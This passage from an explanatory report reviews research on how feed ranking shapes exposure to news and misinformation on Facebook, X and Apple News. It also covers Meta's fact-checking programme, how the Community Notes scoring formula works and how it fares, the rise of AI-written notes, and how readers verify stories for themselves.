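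The researchers' most striking claim, that politicians of the far left and far right took nearly all the recommendations that went to political figures, needs more caution. They count 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right across the five steps, but they also treat politicians as a subset of the creators, who had between 51,000 and 65,000 recommendations at the first and last steps. The subset appears to be larger than the whole, and the researchers do not reconcile the two counts. The claim is also hard to interpret because Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the far left's candidate, was a prolific and popular YouTuber. As the researchers acknowledge, they recorded what YouTube recommended and not everything it had available, so they cannot tell whether the ranking boosted such channels or simply reflected how much they had posted.

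Bots with no viewing history are useful for finding what a system recommends at first, but few people watch without a history. Figeac and colleagues note that earlier audits, which used established viewing histories, found that people's own preferences explained most of the differences in partisan viewing.

### Editors and software with the same articles to choose from

Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared software with editors in an audit of Apple News published in 2020. Apple's editors picked the app's Top Stories, and software picked its Trending Stories. Over two months, the editors drew on a wider range of sources and spread their choices more evenly among them. Trending Stories included more about celebrities and entertainment, while Top Stories included more about policy and international events. Trending Stories had little personalisation, so readers' individual tastes can't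 explain the difference.

*Do not blame it on the algorithm*, a 2018 study by Judith Möller and colleagues, found that several kinds of recommender system all selected articles about as diverse as those chosen by editors. The study simulated what each system would have recommended alongside articles from a Dutch newspaper and compared the results with the editors' own recommendations. The systems included ones based on popularity, on similar readers and on similar articles. Using readers' histories could increase the range of topics.

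The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Bandy and Diakopoulos counted sources across a whole app, while Möller and colleagues examined the mix of topics and tone within sets of articles from one newspaper. A trending list that shows everyone what is already popular will tend to concentrate on a few big outlets, while a newspaper's recommender draws on only one. Both studies are old for this technology, so they are better evidence about the designs they examined than about any feed in use now.

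In both cases, people also limited what the software could choose from, which matters more for the question of who checks the news. Apple chose which publishers could appear in its app, and the Dutch recommenders could choose only articles that the paper had already edited. Within those limits, the software did reasonably well at a job like Mr. Gates's. Google News seems to work in a similar way. *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Voinea, 2025), a review of the research, cites a 2019 study in which Google News recommended largely the same mainstream outlets to different users. X does not limit its feed to preselected publishers or edited articles.

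In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences between people in how strongly they prefer negative stories. Software that learns from clicks can learn these preferences, so even an app with a wide selection of news may reproduce its readers' habits.

### Small changes in belief, and where they occurred

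Changing people's feeds has usually had little effect on their views, at least within a few months. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the ranked and chronological groups in polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation. Iyer describes two related experiments on Facebook during the same election. In one, the researchers removed all reshared posts, which cut both political news and material from untrustworthy sources. In the other, they reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed people's political attitudes. Participants without reshares knew somewhat less about the news, a possible drawback of improving feeds by making posts harder to share. However, this difference appeared only in the sample itself, not once the researchers weighted it to represent Facebook's users.

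*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the newest study in this series, measured how much of what American adults saw came from pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. The share was 1.1% for the median Facebook user and 0.1% for the median Instagram user. Exposure was concentrated, with 23% of Facebook accounts receiving nearly 80% of the material. In a three-month experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users, the researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half the participants, which cut that group's exposure by about 70%. They detected no effect on ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among the people who had seen the most of this material.

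Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, called this good science but warned against reading too much into it, in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A source counted as untrustworthy only once Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so the low figures cover only known repeat offenders. The treatment was also mild, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, in months when the emergency measures were already filtering everyone's feed. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. The fairest conclusion is that removing a small amount of bad material for three months does not change what people already believe. Such a short experiment can't show whether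 years of seeing that material helped form those beliefs.

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed changed some of their political opinions. The study included 1,206 participants who were using the chronological feed when it began. Compared with those who stayed on that feed, those switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The shift across all the policy and news questions was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, and partisanship and hostility to the other party did not change. Switching off the ranked feed had no comparable effect on the 3,759 participants who were already using it.

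The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed, which showed more conservative content than the chronological one, led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following whichever feed they used. If so, the Facebook experiment may have found no effect because its participants had used ranked feeds for years, and switching the ranking off could not undo its earlier influence. This is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The result held after adjusting for those differences, but people who seek out that setting may be unusual in ways that no survey recorded. The changes were also in opinions on contested questions, so they do not show that anyone came to believe something false.

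Experiments on individual users also miss how ranking affects what gets posted. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this changes what is available to everyone. When Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, the posts in it still came from people and publishers who were writing for the ranked feed. Comparing the two groups of users therefore cannot detect the kind of pressure BuzzFeed complained about.

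### The doctor who died after a vaccination

Counting untrustworthy sources also leaves out what trustworthy ones get wrong. In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported in a headline that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a covid vaccine and that the Centers for Disease Control were investigating why. Both statements were true. The story had nearly 55 million views on Facebook in the first three months of the year, making it one of the most viewed on the platform.

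Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated what stories like this did in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They began with 13,206 links about vaccines that had circulated on Facebook in that period. In survey experiments with 18,725 people in total, they showed participants a sample of the material and asked how willing they were to be vaccinated. From the answers, together with ratings by ordinary readers and a machine-learning model, they predicted the effect of each remaining link. The last step was a multiplication:

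total impact = number of views × change in vaccination intention per view

A single view of a story that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more than a single view of a typical unflagged story. But the flagged stories had only 8.7 million views in total, less than a sixth of the number for the *Tribune* story alone. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines each had a weaker effect but were far more common, and their total impact was 46 times that of the flagged stories, a figure that UTS also cites.

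The exact multiple is less certain than the general conclusion, because it depends on what survey respondents said they intended to do after seeing a story and on a model's predictions for thousands of links that nobody tested. Allen and colleagues also did not measure how many of the views came from Facebook's ranking and how many the story would have had anyway. But the gap in views is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the estimated effects were far off.

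Fact-checking would not have stopped the doctor's story, because nothing in it was false. Readers needed to know that millions of people had been vaccinated by then and that a death two weeks later may have had another cause. The publisher is responsible for supplying that context, which is harder when most people see only the headline as they scroll past. Facebook's software then promoted the story as it would any successful one. The publisher and the platform each did something routine, and together they gave a frightening and unrepresentative case an enormous audience. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' method would not count the *Tribune* as an untrustworthy source, and a good rating of sources would probably have pushed the story higher.

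### Turning the news down and up again

The clearest sign that these effects depend on a company's choices comes from Facebook, where Meta began reducing the amount of news and political content in the feed in 2021. Talaga and colleagues studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, along with the 7.9 billion reactions to them. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions fell by about 78%, far more than after the better-known changes of 2018, even though the outlets were not posting less. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose over the same years.

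Reactions are a proxy for views, and they would also fall if people saw the same amount of news but stopped reacting to it. Talaga and colleagues checked reactions against view counts. They also found that Facebook's user base had not shrunk, that other platforms showed no matching decline, and that news consumption had not dropped in general. Meta's ranking is therefore by far the best explanation, although the study did not randomly assign users.

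Low-quality outlets lost the most during those years and gained the most when Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. The recovery had already begun around the November election, and the data end about five weeks after the announcement, too early to show where things settled. The emergency measures of late 2020 had lowered unreliable sources relative to reliable ones, but turning down news as a subject lowered both, so people who relied on Facebook for news also saw less reporting from reliable sources.

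A platform can also add news. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed what 9,386 American users saw on their desktop computers. One ranking added posts matched to each user's interests from 95 credible news sources of varied politics. The 1,444 people in this group became slightly less hostile to the other party than the control group, which had the platforms' usual ranking. Across all five rankings combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

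The researchers meant the added news to make people better informed, but there is less evidence that it did. They found no effect on news knowledge across the five groups combined. However, they had designed the other four rankings to reduce polarisation, so the average could have hidden a modest gain among people who got extra news. The extension also could not change what people saw on their phones. The companies worry that better feeds would drive users away. Together, the five rankings cut use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and raised use of X by 19.

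The effects of ranking on exposure to news and falsehoods differ between platforms and can change over time on the same platform. Ranking halved the presence of news organisations on X in 2023 and limited untrustworthy sources on Facebook in 2020, and both results depended on settings that the companies could change without telling anyone. Attitudes changed little in any of these experiments, though the X results suggest that starting to use a ranked feed has a different effect from leaving one. Some of the Facebook findings are already out of date. In April 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, including the list of repeat offenders that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had used. According to UTS, they acknowledge that the intervention they tested is no longer possible there and that exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably.

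## Checking claims after they have spread: fact-checkers and Community Notes

Social network users publish without an editor's approval, so checking usually begins after people have seen the claim. A checker then has to pick a few claims out of millions, and the correction has to reach people who have already read the original and scrolled on.

Fact-checkers were working this way before the platforms became involved. FactCheck.org started in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007, both mainly to check what American politicians said. They published their findings as articles, but people who believed a claim had little reason to look them up. Facebook could attach the findings to the claim itself. It began working with fact-checkers to do so in December 2016, after an election campaign in which invented stories had spread widely on the site. Twitter, now X, later built Community Notes, a system in which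 users write short corrections and other users rate them. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a system like X's.

### From suspicious post to warning label

Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the procedure, which still applies outside the United States. If the false rumour about the hospital appeared on Facebook in France, Meta's software would look for signs that it might be false, such as users reporting the post as false or commenting that they don't believe it. Meta might show the post lower in the feed before anyone had reviewed it. Fact-checkers look through the posts the software flags and choose which to check by their own editorial standards, as PolitiFact explained in its account of the American programme. They can also find posts themselves. To check the rumour, a fact-checker might ring the hospital, look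 up public records or trace a photograph to its source. The fact-checker then gives the post a rating, which determines what Meta does next.

| Rating | Warning label | Reach in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| False, or Altered (misleadingly edited or synthetic media) | Yes | Cut dramatically |
| Partly False | Yes | Cut by less |
| Missing Context | Yes | Generally not cut |
| Satire, or True | No | Not cut |

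Software also finds and labels copies of the post. It generally does not label posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. Meta notifies people who have already shared the post and warns those who are about to. Pages and accounts that repeatedly share material rated False or Altered temporarily lose reach and the ability to advertise or earn money.

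Fact-checkers would have given the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor a "Missing Context" rating at most. Meta would then have labelled it and stopped recommending it, but people would still have seen it when their friends shared it.

Meta paid for fact-check articles that its partners linked to specific posts, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025), a guide by the news agency AFP, itself a partner. At the time of the announcement, the programme had 80 media organisations worldwide. Ten of them, including AFP, *USA Today* and PolitiFact, worked on American posts. All of them needed certification from a fact-checkers' network that audits its members.

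Meta decided which posts were exempt from fact-checking. Fact-checkers could not label anything posted by a politician or a candidate for office, so some of the people with the largest audiences were exempt. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* also exempts opinion, clear satire and business disputes. Fact-checkers determined whether a claim was true, and Meta chose the penalty and who could receive it. An author who disagreed with a rating could appeal to the fact-checker.

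### Meta's reasons for ending it

Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. He said the system had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). He also accused the fact-checkers of being politically biased and destroying more trust than they had created. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, the company then stopped giving American accounts strikes for sharing fact-checked posts and, apart from certain hoaxes, stopped demoting those posts for people in the United States.

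The fact-checkers replied that Meta was blaming them for its own rules. The Journal (2025), an Irish partner in the programme, pointed out that fact-checkers undergo a yearly audit, that they must have no ties to parties or candidates, and that Meta had consistently praised their work. The fact-checkers have the stronger argument on censorship, because it was Meta that reduced the reach of posts, and it could have stopped doing so while keeping the labels.

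The charge of bias is harder to settle. In its announcement, Meta estimated how often it wrongly removed posts, but not how often the fact-checkers' ratings were wrong. Many Americans share the suspicion, and in a survey cited in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side.

If fact-checkers label more posts from the right, they may be biased, or people on the right may post more falsehoods. In 2025, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand tried to separate these explanations by using Community Notes, where a correction needs support from people who usually disagree. They found that users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that having more Republicans on X did not explain the gap. Professional fact-checkers had no say in those verdicts, so their bias can't be the main reason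 for it.

Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, and their selection can be biased. A fact-checker who examines twice as many Republican claims as Democratic ones will rate more Republican claims false, even if every rating is correct. Editors have always had the same freedom to choose what to cover. Partisan selection is a reasonable worry about fact-checking, but Meta has produced no evidence that it was widespread.

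### How Community Notes measures agreement

X's Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Any contributor could write a note on a post that seemed misleading, and other contributors rated the note as helpful or not. At first a note succeeded if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, a rule that an organised group could easily exploit. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, X's Keith Coleman recalled that the team wanted notes on polarising subjects such as covid to seem helpful even to people who normally disagree with each other.

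Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the vote count with a formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is the general tendency of raters to approve of notes, and the rater intercept is how lenient one rater is. The factors represent viewpoint. A rater with a positive factor tends to like notes with positive factors and dislike notes with negative ones. The software estimates all these numbers together by looking for the set that best reproduces the ratings, so nobody has to enter anyone's politics.

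A note's intercept measures the approval that raters' leniency and viewpoints don't account for. In the published version, a note appears if its intercept is at least 0.40. The system marks a note as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and two raters each have an intercept of 0, one with a factor of +1 and the other with a factor of −1.

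| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with factor +1 | Helpful (1) | Helpful (1) |
| Rater with factor −1 | Helpful (1) | Not helpful (0) |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Note intercept** | **0.8** | **0.3** |
| Appears on the post | Yes | No |

For Note A, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 matches both raters' ratings, so the formula needs no adjustment for viewpoint. For Note B, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the rater who liked it and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the one who did not.

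If eight more people with a factor of +1 approve of Note B, its intercept stays at 0.3, because the existing numbers already fit their ratings. The note then has 90% approval, enough to pass under the old rule, but it still does not appear.

The real calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. This matters when only one camp has rated a note. If only the +1 side has rated it, and approves, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.8 would fit, but the penalty is smallest when the intercept is about 0.13 and the factor about 0.67. A note that only one side has rated therefore stays hidden, even if that side strongly approves of it.

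After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, and those who had written poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They help keep out saboteurs, but they also exclude people who are often in the minority, including any who are right.

X has since made the rule more complicated. The threshold in its public code now varies, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Another filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. According to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X began testing another scoring method in November 2025 after critics complained that notes were slow. Meta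 built its own version on X's code and says it cannot specify exactly how many ratings a note needs.

The Community Notes formula does not measure truth directly, and neither do the formulas that rank the feed. Agreement between people who usually disagree is a better indicator of truth than the number of comments, but it fails when both sides share a mistake. The Oversight Board worries about countries where groups that otherwise disagree share a prejudice against a minority. An expert told the Board that the software might even divide users by their views of a football star, if that best explained how they rated notes.

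In practice, the factor seems to capture political differences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that it matched the main political divide in 13 countries. The software is working as its designers intended, but this also means that corrections on the most divisive political questions are the least likely to be published.

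### What happens when a correction appears

The notes that do appear are mostly accurate, at least on the subject researchers have checked most carefully. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 published notes about covid vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test because contributors can link to a large body of research, whereas they have much less to cite when writing about an hour-old video of a riot.

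Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change minds by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with a note and some without. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the formula were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old vote count. But the team had used that earlier survey to pick the formula, which tends to overstate the chosen formula's effect, so 26% is the more reliable estimate.

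Oddly, the notes had no significant effect on how "accurate" people rated the post. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but felt the post expressed a larger truth.

In live tests, Twitter withheld notes from some users. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post than those who didn't. These are the company's own results from a small early programme, but the users were reacting to real posts in their own feeds.

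Warning labels from professional fact-checkers have effects of a similar size. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in a 2024 paper and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Zuckerberg may be right that fact-checkers had lost the trust of many users, but labels worked to some extent even on them. (The experiments measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do.)

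Unlike a label, demotion reduces how many more people see a post. In an internal email that BuzzFeed News obtained in October 2017, a Facebook manager wrote that a false rating cut a story's future views by 80%, but that getting one typically took more than three days. Outsiders could not check the 80% figure. If it was roughly right, demotion was far more effective per post than any label could be, though it usually came after the story had peaked in popularity.

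A note carries no such penalty on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. In *Community Notes*, Meta promises authors that a note will not affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. Meta also notifies some people who commented on or reposted a post before the note appeared, which newspapers could not do for readers who missed a correction.

### Most notes never appear

Most of the notes that contributors write on X are not shown publicly. The Oversight Board cites a study of notes from January 2021 to January 2025 in which 8.3% reached helpful status and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Meta reported a publication rate of about 6% in September 2025.

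A low rate can be appropriate, because many notes are unnecessary or badly sourced and should stay hidden. Another study the Board cites is more worrying. It looked at misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and found that users never saw the note on 74% of them.

Estimates of the delay differ enormously because researchers time different things.

| Source | What it timed | Delay |
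|---|---|---|
| Analysis cited by the Oversight Board | Original post to published note, average | 65.7 hours |
| Study cited by the Oversight Board | Delay for notes that reached helpful status, average | 26 hours |
| LatamChequea | Time for a note to appear, average | 14 days |
| R Street Institute | Writing of a note to its first verdict, median | About 6 hours |

The longest estimate of the delay comes from LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers that opposes replacing its members with notes. A few notes that waited months can pull an average far above the typical case. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives the shortest estimate. It covers notes written from September 2025 to March 2026, but it leaves out the time before each note was written and counts only notes that got a verdict, good or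 bad. Even six hours is slow for a post that collects most of its views on the first day. Fact-checkers who took three days were no faster, although the demotion of the post after their check was lasting.

Community Notes did badly during the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in England. Five prominent accounts that pushed false information on X collected more than 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, only one received a note, according to research submitted to the Oversight Board. Not all of those posts will have needed a correction, but very likely more than one did.

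Organised groups can also take a note down. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine got an accurate note within hours. The account behind the claim, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its "helpful" status. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. They can't prove that the appeals brought down each note, but a simulation cited by the Oversight Board suggests that hostile raters can suppress a chosen note even when they make up only 5% to 20% of all raters.

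### AI accounts write half the notes

Most of this would matter less if contributors could write good notes faster. In September 2025, AI accounts began writing notes on X, though human contributors still rated them. R Street Institute counted 31,464 notes from 24 such accounts by late March. These were 7.4% of all notes written in that period and 13.9% of those that appeared publicly.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
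|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that appeared | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of political notes that appeared | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ratings used for each note that appeared | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the AI accounts because X at first let them write only on posts for which users had requested a note, while human contributors could pick any post, including a great many jokes. But the gap is wide, and raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced. Because ratings are scarcer than notes, a writer who needs a third as many ratings for each successful note lets the system correct more posts. The waiting time hardly changed, which makes sense if all notes have to wait for human raters. An AI account may still save time by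 drafting its note sooner after the post goes up.

The share of notes written by AI accounts then grew quickly. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put it at about 22.9% of helpful notes and expected it to reach half by December, but it did so in May. According to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of that month.

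Half of the corrections that X users saw thus came from eight accounts, in a system meant to draw on a broad crowd. When R Street Institute did its study, X had not published who operated these accounts or which models they used. The ratings are still a safeguard, because people with differing views have to approve each note. But they protect less against an error that sounds reasonable to everyone, and if the eight accounts rely on similar models, they may repeat the same error many times. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI accounts submit notes, though a person may use AI to help write one.

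### Whether notes can replace fact-checkers

Ordinary people can judge accuracy quite well under the right conditions. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which ratings from small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. In such studies, researchers choose the headlines and pay people to rate all of them. Community Notes contributors, however, are unpaid and choose which posts to review, so nothing requires them to address a dangerous medical claim quickly, or at all.

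In September 2025, Meta's Community Notes had about 70,000 contributors, who had written 15,000 notes. A year later, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026. It also said that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under its old American programme.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found those notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. Among the Instagram posts without a note were false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP picks what it checks, so these rates don't show whether contributors were correcting other falsehoods that mattered just as much. They do show that contributors are not doing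 the fact-checkers' old job. Meta answered that its programme is young compared with X's and needs time.

Mündges, who coordinates a European network of fact-checkers, compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million items in the European Union that carried a fact-check label in 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks, because software attached most of those labels to copies, and one article could account for thousands. He also writes that every copy of a post needs its own note, but Meta says a note can spread to nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. Still, his numbers are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim to have doubled the old volume, unless the United States had far fewer labels than Europe or Meta is counting copies that get a note. Meta has not published the data needed to check this.

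Community Notes also often rely on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. The Oversight Board cites research that found fact-checkers among the sources that X's contributors linked to most often. R Street Institute found this especially in AI-written notes, which often cited Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. The sites that human contributors cited most included X's own pages and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams, so the reliance on fact-checkers varies with the subject. Where notes do rely on fact-checkers, volunteers have fewer articles to link to when a platform stops paying them.

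Meta's fact-checking programme continues outside the United States, but the Board reports that Meta renewed its partners' contracts for 2026 at reduced funding. On 9 September 2026, the company began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. People there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the public can't see the results yet, and the fact-checkers keep working during the test. Meta hopes notes will eventually end the need for fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta has announced no such test in the European Union, where the law obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks of this kind.

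*Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea's 47 member organisations asked Meta not to turn the test into a replacement for fact-checking. They have an obvious financial interest in Meta's decision. The Oversight Board, which has less of one, said much the same the day after the announcement. In March it had advised Meta to leave countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies out of the first expansion until the company could show that it protects contributors' identities. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, where governments have jailed journalists.

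Many fact-checkers would accept a combination of fact-checking and notes. Some have proposed that notes by certified fact-checkers appear automatically or that their ratings count for more, which would add speed and expertise but lose some of the neutrality that makes notes attractive to sceptics. Meta could also keep both systems, with fact-checkers handling urgent and divisive claims and contributors adding context to posts that fact-checkers may not touch, such as those of politicians. Instead, it says it will publish notes in the test countries and move away from fact-checking there once it is confident that notes are working well, but it has not said what result would persuade it that they aren't.

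## How well readers verify news for themselves

Most false posts never get a fact-check or a note, so readers usually have to decide for themselves, often with little evidence, whether to believe them. A feed shows a newspaper's report and an anonymous account's rumour in the same typeface and the same size of box, with the source's name in small print. Readers who don't notice who published a story can't use the publisher's record to judge it. In a 2017 British study, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Nic Newman tracked people's browsing and then asked them where they had read particular stories. People who had gone straight to a news site remembered its name 81% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had come from social media and 37% for those who had come from a search engine.

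Companies and governments ask readers to check information for themselves. Under ChatGPT's text box, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and tells users to check important information. Facebook has published ten tips for spotting fake news. Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies have all run campaigns urging people to look up suspicious stories in a search engine, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Education policy often treats verification as a skill each person can learn. In Australian survey results reported by the New England Times, 50% of people who had received news literacy education said they would check a doubtful story with a news source they trust, compared with 36% of those who had not. The lessons may not explain the whole gap, since people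 who have had them probably differ in other ways too.

In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, part of its 2025 survey, 38% of respondents said they would go to a trusted news source, the most common answer, ahead of official sources and search engines. People under 35 were much more likely than older people to mention other users' comments, social media or AI chatbots. Thirteen percent of respondents didn't know what they would do, rising to 29% among people who could not place themselves politically. People with little formal education were less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. The institute warns that many people overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check, so these answers are better evidence of where people think they should look than of what they do.

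### The arithmetic of checking

If 100,000 readers each spend three minutes checking a story, they spend 5,000 hours in total, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A news desk might check the same story once in two hours. Even if only one reader in a hundred checks it, the total is 50 hours, and the other 99,000 readers learn nothing from the checking unless those who did it tell them. A reader who checks twenty stories a day, at three minutes each, spends an hour a day doing so.

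This comparison ignores some advantages of having many people check. A knowledgeable reader can catch a mistake that a news desk missed, and readers can save time by checking only what seems odd or important. But most readers can't check a story the way a reporter can. A reporter can ring a hospital about a rumour that its emergency ward is closing, whereas 100,000 readers ringing would jam the switchboard. In three minutes each, most readers can only find out whether somebody else has already verified the story. If nobody has, their combined 5,000 hours of searching will not replace a call to the hospital.

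### Sharing without opening the link

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said they had checked the facts in a news story themselves. Records of online behaviour suggest that most of them don't do so often. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), Sundar, Snyder and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. That amounts to about 80 billion unread shares over the four years, according to *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, a news release from the university NJIT. Sundar told Penn State, his university, that he had assumed people read and thought about what they shared.

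People were more likely to share political stories without clicking on them when the stories were extreme or matched their own politics. Among 2,969 links to false stories, conservatives did more of the sharing than liberals, partly because many of the links came from conservative sites. Some people who shared a story without clicking may have already read it on the newspaper's own site, but this is unlikely to explain all of the shares without clicks, which made up three-quarters of the total. People who saw only a headline and a picture had not verified the story.

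Some people also believe they can stay informed without following the news because friends and feeds will deliver whatever matters. In a 2017 paper, Homero Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues called this the "news finds me" perception and found that Americans who held it used traditional news less and, over time, knew less about politics. To check a story, these people would have to start a search they don't normally make.

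Sundar and colleagues suggest that platforms could prompt users to read an article before sharing it (reported in Marino, 2025, *Spreading Misinformation with Careless Sharing*). Twitter tried this in 2020 and, by its own figures, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Opening an article is not enough to verify it, however, because a false article usually supports its own headline.

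### Searching for a false story

Aslett and colleagues tested the usual advice to look a story up. They ran five experiments with Americans, using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. In the first, they sent people articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a random half to search online before judging them. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and their most common rating counted as correct. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

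The other experiments varied the timing, the subject and the method. In three of them, the researchers asked people to judge an article, encouraged them to search, and then asked them to judge it again.

| Experiment | When people searched | Change in rating false articles as true | Change in rating true articles as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | Within 48 hours | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
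| 2. Same people, before and after | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people, before and after | 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people, covid articles | Within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed their answer to false. People who looked up the same articles months later, when more fact-checks might have been available, were misled about as often.

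Searching also tended to raise belief in true news, and in the first and last experiments it raised that belief more than belief in false news. It seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they had just read. The increase for true stories came mainly from low-quality sites, where readers had more reason for doubt and then found the same story on other sites. Since most news is true, a person who looked up everything might end up with more accurate beliefs overall. But the campaigns tell people to search when they are suspicious, which is when the story is most likely to be false and the search most likely to mislead them.

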